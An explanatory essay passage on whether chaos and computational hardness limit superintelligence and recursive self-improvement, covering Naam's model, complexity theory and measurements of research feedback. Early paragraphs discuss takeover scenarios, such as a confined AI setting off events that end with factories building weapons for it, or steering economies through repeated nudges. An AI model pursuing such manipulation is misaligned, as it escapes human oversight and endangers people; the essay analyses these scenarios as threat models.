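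Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method is to wait until the system comes close to the desired state, then adjust a setting such as a voltage. Spacecraft controllers correct unstable orbits in a similar way. The James Webb Space Telescope would drift away from its orbit, which is about 1.5 million km from the Earth, so it fires its thrusters briefly about every three weeks.

The controller of a chaotic system must measure and act faster than errors grow, and its nudges must be strong enough to correct them. Clouds and winds change in far too many places for one nudge to hold them steady. AI Impacts notes that anyone steering the weather would have to adjust their inputs daily. A superintelligence steering an economy or a political movement would also need to keep intervening, which would give people more chances to notice and stop it.

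Chaos makes some plans for taking over the world implausible. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice. This sets off a long chain of events that ends with factories building weapons for the AI. Nobody could predict such a chain, but an AI wouldn't need to if it could send messages, watch the results and change its plan.

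### Does intelligence matter less over long horizons?

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that physics limits even an agent with unlimited computing power, and that chaos caps some of its abilities. According to AI Impacts, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that great skill helps most with short-term goals, where detailed predictions are possible. Long-term goals, in their view, depend more on rough rules of thumb, so a much more intelligent agent has less of an advantage.

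Barak and Edelman's evidence includes Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive ability, on average, than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work presumably involves longer time horizons. They conclude that an advanced AI running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive who used AI advisers for short-term tasks.

The Swedish data are weak evidence for this. AI Impacts points out that a chief executive may also need charisma, so firms may accept a lower test score to get it. The data also cover only the human range of ability. AI Impacts agrees that unpredictability reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but not to zero. Finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult, and people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable.

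Long-term success also doesn't require long-term prediction. Small advantages in each decision can add up, as they do in chess, so a firm can get far ahead over ten years without being able to forecast that far. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* makes the related point that a capable planner would look for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that such arguments prove too much, because they apply equally to people. Humans can't predict the weather a month ahead either, yet they have changed the planet far more than other animals have.

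Speed may also matter more than foresight in an unpredictable world. When forecasts go out of date quickly, an agent that can revise its plans every minute has an advantage over one that revises them every week. Barak and Edelman's human chief executive could use AI advisers that work just as fast, but would lose much of that speed by reviewing every decision before acting.

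## Does hardness stop a system from improving itself?

An AI system that is good at research can help design its successor, which may be better at designing the next one. AI systems have already found faster ways to multiply matrices, a basic operation in neural networks, and they help write the code for new AI systems. This feedback could cause an intelligence explosion if each generation improves enough on the last, but the gains could dwindle if better systems quickly become harder to design.

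### Naam's shrinking improvements

Naam expects the gains from self-improvement to shrink in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He compares the problem to chemistry, where even the fastest and least accurate ways of simulating N particles take about N² steps. If designing intelligence is an N² problem too, he writes, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be only 19%, and all the gains together would at most double the first AI's intelligence.

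In a simple model that reproduces these figures, the team has intelligence 1, the AI has intelligence 2, and designing a mind takes work equal to the square of its intelligence. The team did the 2² = 4 units of work for the AI in one generation. The AI works twice as fast, so it does 8 units in the same time, enough to design a mind of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next minds reach about 3.4 and 3.7, but none can pass 4, because a mind of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work per generation, just enough to design another of intelligence 4.

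Besides the N² scaling, this ceiling assumes that every generation gets the same amount of time and that every design starts from nothing. If a mind of intelligence 4 worked for twice as long, it could design one of about 5.7. Gwern similarly objects that although each doubling of intelligence may need much more computation than the last, nothing stops an AI from using more.

Suppose instead that generations stay the same length but designers keep what earlier ones learned. Going from intelligence 1 to 2 then takes only 4 − 1 = 3 units of work. If a team of intelligence 1 does that in one generation, the next three generations reach intelligence of about 3.2, 4.4 and 5.7. The gains settle at about 1.5 per generation, so intelligence keeps rising without a ceiling.

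### Growth without a ceiling

More generally, suppose that reaching intelligence I takes Iᵏ units of work in total, and that a system of intelligence I does I units of work per unit of time. A small increase dI then costs k × Iᵏ⁻¹ × dI units of work. Dividing the rate of work by the cost of each further unit of intelligence gives the speed of growth:

dI/dt = I²⁻ᵏ / k

The table starts from a system of intelligence 1. One unit of time is how long that system would take to do as much work as designing it required.

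| Total work to reach I | How intelligence grows | Time to reach 10 | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √I (k = ½) | becomes infinite at time 1 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| I (k = 1) | exponentially | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| I² (k = 2) | linearly | 18 | about 2,000 |
| I³ (k = 3) | like the square root of time | about 150 | 1.5 million |
| eᴵ⁻¹ | roughly logarithmically | about 900 | about 10⁴³¹ |

If k is above 1, the percentage gains shrink over time, but intelligence still grows without limit. Naam is therefore right that quadratic difficulty prevents an explosion in this model, but wrong that progress would stop at a doubling. With exponential difficulty, the difference between slowing and stopping matters little in practice, because the wait would be 10⁴³¹ units of time.

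Intelligence has no natural unit, which makes claims about its growth hard to interpret. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess ratings. A steady rise in Elo points means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, so the same progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. Naam avoids this in a follow-up post by defining intelligence as the ability to do AI research. On that definition, k = 2 means that doubling all the research ever done makes further research about 41% faster, while an explosion requires the same doubling to make it more than twice as fast.

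The explosive case is also idealised. In 1985 Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they design. If the first doubling in chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months and so on, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But designing and making a chip takes some minimum time. If no doubling could take less than a month, speed would eventually double once a month until something else stopped it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the time per generation shrinks towards zero, which it treats as highly unlikely.

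### What growing hardware adds

Naam notes in his follow-up post that his growth curves leave out the gains from new hardware. Suppose hardware speed doubles every year, whatever the AI does. In the differential equation, intelligence then eventually doubles every year if difficulty is quadratic, doubles every two years if it is cubic, and rises by roughly one unit a year if each extra unit doubles the total work needed. Even Naam's own series, with its fixed generations and fresh starts, has no ceiling if hardware speed doubles every generation, because intelligence eventually doubles every generation too.

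But faster hardware also takes research. Naam points out that Intel used tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped design the next ones. This feedback helped sustain Moore's law, but the time per doubling stayed roughly constant. In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

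Each new chip would make Solomonoff's AI researchers think faster, whereas Intel's engineers only got better tools. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can also speed up while each step takes more work, if enough people work in parallel and share their results. An AI company could copy its AI researchers as far as its hardware allowed. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that this would be less effective than it sounds, because adding agents to a problem produces more repetition and loss.

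### Other arguments about diminishing returns

The programmer Matt Mahoney offered a proof that self-improvement brings only logarithmic gains. He measured the knowledge in a program by its *algorithmic information*, the length of the shortest program that could produce it. If a program rewrites itself n times without outside input, anyone can describe the result as "run the original and take version n". This description is only about log₂ n bits longer than the original's, or about 30 bits longer after a billion rewrites.

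But Mahoney's measure ignores computing time. A Go program that starts with the rules and learns by playing against itself can become far stronger than any human. By this measure it has learned almost nothing, because anyone with its short training program and the same random numbers could reproduce the trained version. His limit also doesn't apply to an AI that runs experiments, because the results are outside input.

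David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues against an intelligence explosion on broader grounds. Good ideas get harder to find, resources are limited, and one component that nobody can improve may limit overall progress. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training an AI, making one of them free only halves the cost.

Thorstad also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement in areas such as chess and Go. But they measured playing strength in Elo points, and a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds of winning.

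In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky is more optimistic about how much capability a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. Part of his evidence is that human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size within a few million years, although large brains need a lot of energy. He argues that natural selection wouldn't have kept favouring larger brains if the benefits had fallen off steeply.

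Gwern adds that humans have 113 times as many neurons as cats and are probably not 113 times as intelligent, yet humans have remade the planet. So diminishing returns don't rule out large effects. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not skill at designing brains, so neither example shows how hard it is to design a better mind.

### Does designing a mind have a known complexity?

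Naam took N² from chemistry, and nobody has proved that designing minds has quadratic difficulty, or any other particular difficulty. It isn't clear what such a theorem would say, because complexity theory studies problems with instances of every size, and "design a mind better than this one" describes a single instance. One could instead pose the computational problem of finding a program of limited length that gives the right answer to every example in a list. Versions of this problem are NP-hard.

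Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether a neural network with only three units can separate a set of "yes" examples from a set of "no" examples is NP-complete when the number of inputs can grow. Two of the units each make a straight cut through the data, and the third combines their results. If only one cut is allowed, linear programming can decide in polynomial time whether it can separate the examples.

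Engineers nevertheless train networks with billions of adjustable numbers. They use *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change to each number would affect the network's errors, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce those errors, and repeats. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because engineers tolerate some mistakes and choose networks much larger than the smallest that could do the job, which gives them many settings that work well. Real data also have patterns that the theorem's hardest examples lack. Blum and Rivest also showed that a hard training problem can become easy if the network represents its inputs in a richer way.

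Training fails on some patterns. If gradient descent could learn from examples to predict the output of a well-designed cipher, it would break the cipher. So what a network can learn depends on the patterns in the data as well as on the network's size.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer who can collect examples of what people do in different situations and must produce a program of limited size that behaves like a person noticeably more often than it would by chance. According to the proof, a fast method for doing this would also solve a problem that theorists already consider intractable. That problem is to tell whether some small program fits the data perfectly or every small program does little better than guessing.

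Michael Guerzhoy objected later that year that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof turns the hard problem into particular sets of examples, and nobody has shown that these resemble human behaviour. The theorem rules out a method that can learn anything a small program could produce, including the output of ciphers, but not a method that learns from people. Guerzhoy adds that repairing the proof would require defining "human-like" exactly and analysing which patterns a given system learns most easily. His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands.

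### Measuring the feedback loop

AI systems have improved SAT solvers and appear to have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but neither achievement shows how much they speed up AI research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate this. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. The answer depends on the product of three quantities:

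1. **The return to research.** *Algorithmic efficiency* triples each year, meaning that a given level of capability needs a third as much training computation. Research inputs, mainly staff and computing for experiments, also roughly triple each year. So 1% more research effort brings about 1% more efficiency.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests.
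3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research gets done for each extra ECI point, and it is the hardest to measure.

Progress keeps accelerating if the product is above 1. With these estimates, that requires each extra ECI point to make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

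The same figures give a rough value for k in Naam's model. A gain of 9% per point implies a k of about 1.8, close to his guess of 2, while a gain of 15% corresponds to the threshold k = 1. k is about 3.5 if AI has only doubled productivity, which is the upper end of what technical workers reported in a survey by the research group METR.

Cunningham and colleagues also list other estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The table shows how much each would change the 15% threshold if research inputs still tripled every year and nothing else changed.

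| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training of small models | 1.5 times | 42% |
| Initial training of the largest models | 2.5 times | 18% |
| Initial training, used in the main calculation | 3 times | 15% |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5 times | 13% |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10 times | 7% |

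Under the highest estimate, even a 9% gain per point would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

The feedback seems to be getting stronger. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Claude Mythos Preview did better in 64% of cases in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Limited computing power may still hold progress back. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work outside final training runs, so AI researchers that think faster may still have to wait for results. AI systems might also improve quickly at tasks whose answers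 are easy to check, such as speeding up a program, without getting much better at other work.

These measurements are uncertain, but they are more informative about self-improvement than complexity classes are. √I, I, I² and I³ all grow no faster than a polynomial, yet √I leads to an explosion and I³ to very slow growth. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't establish which of them describes AI research, but measuring how much each improvement speeds up the next is a direct way to investigate it.

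Even precise measurements couldn't settle whether an explosion will happen because, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, returns measured over a limited range may rise or fall later. Feedback too weak for an explosion can still matter a great deal. By a rough calculation, a 9% gain per point would make progress more than twice as fast as without feedback. If AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress at the human pace would take one year, even if the pace never increased again.
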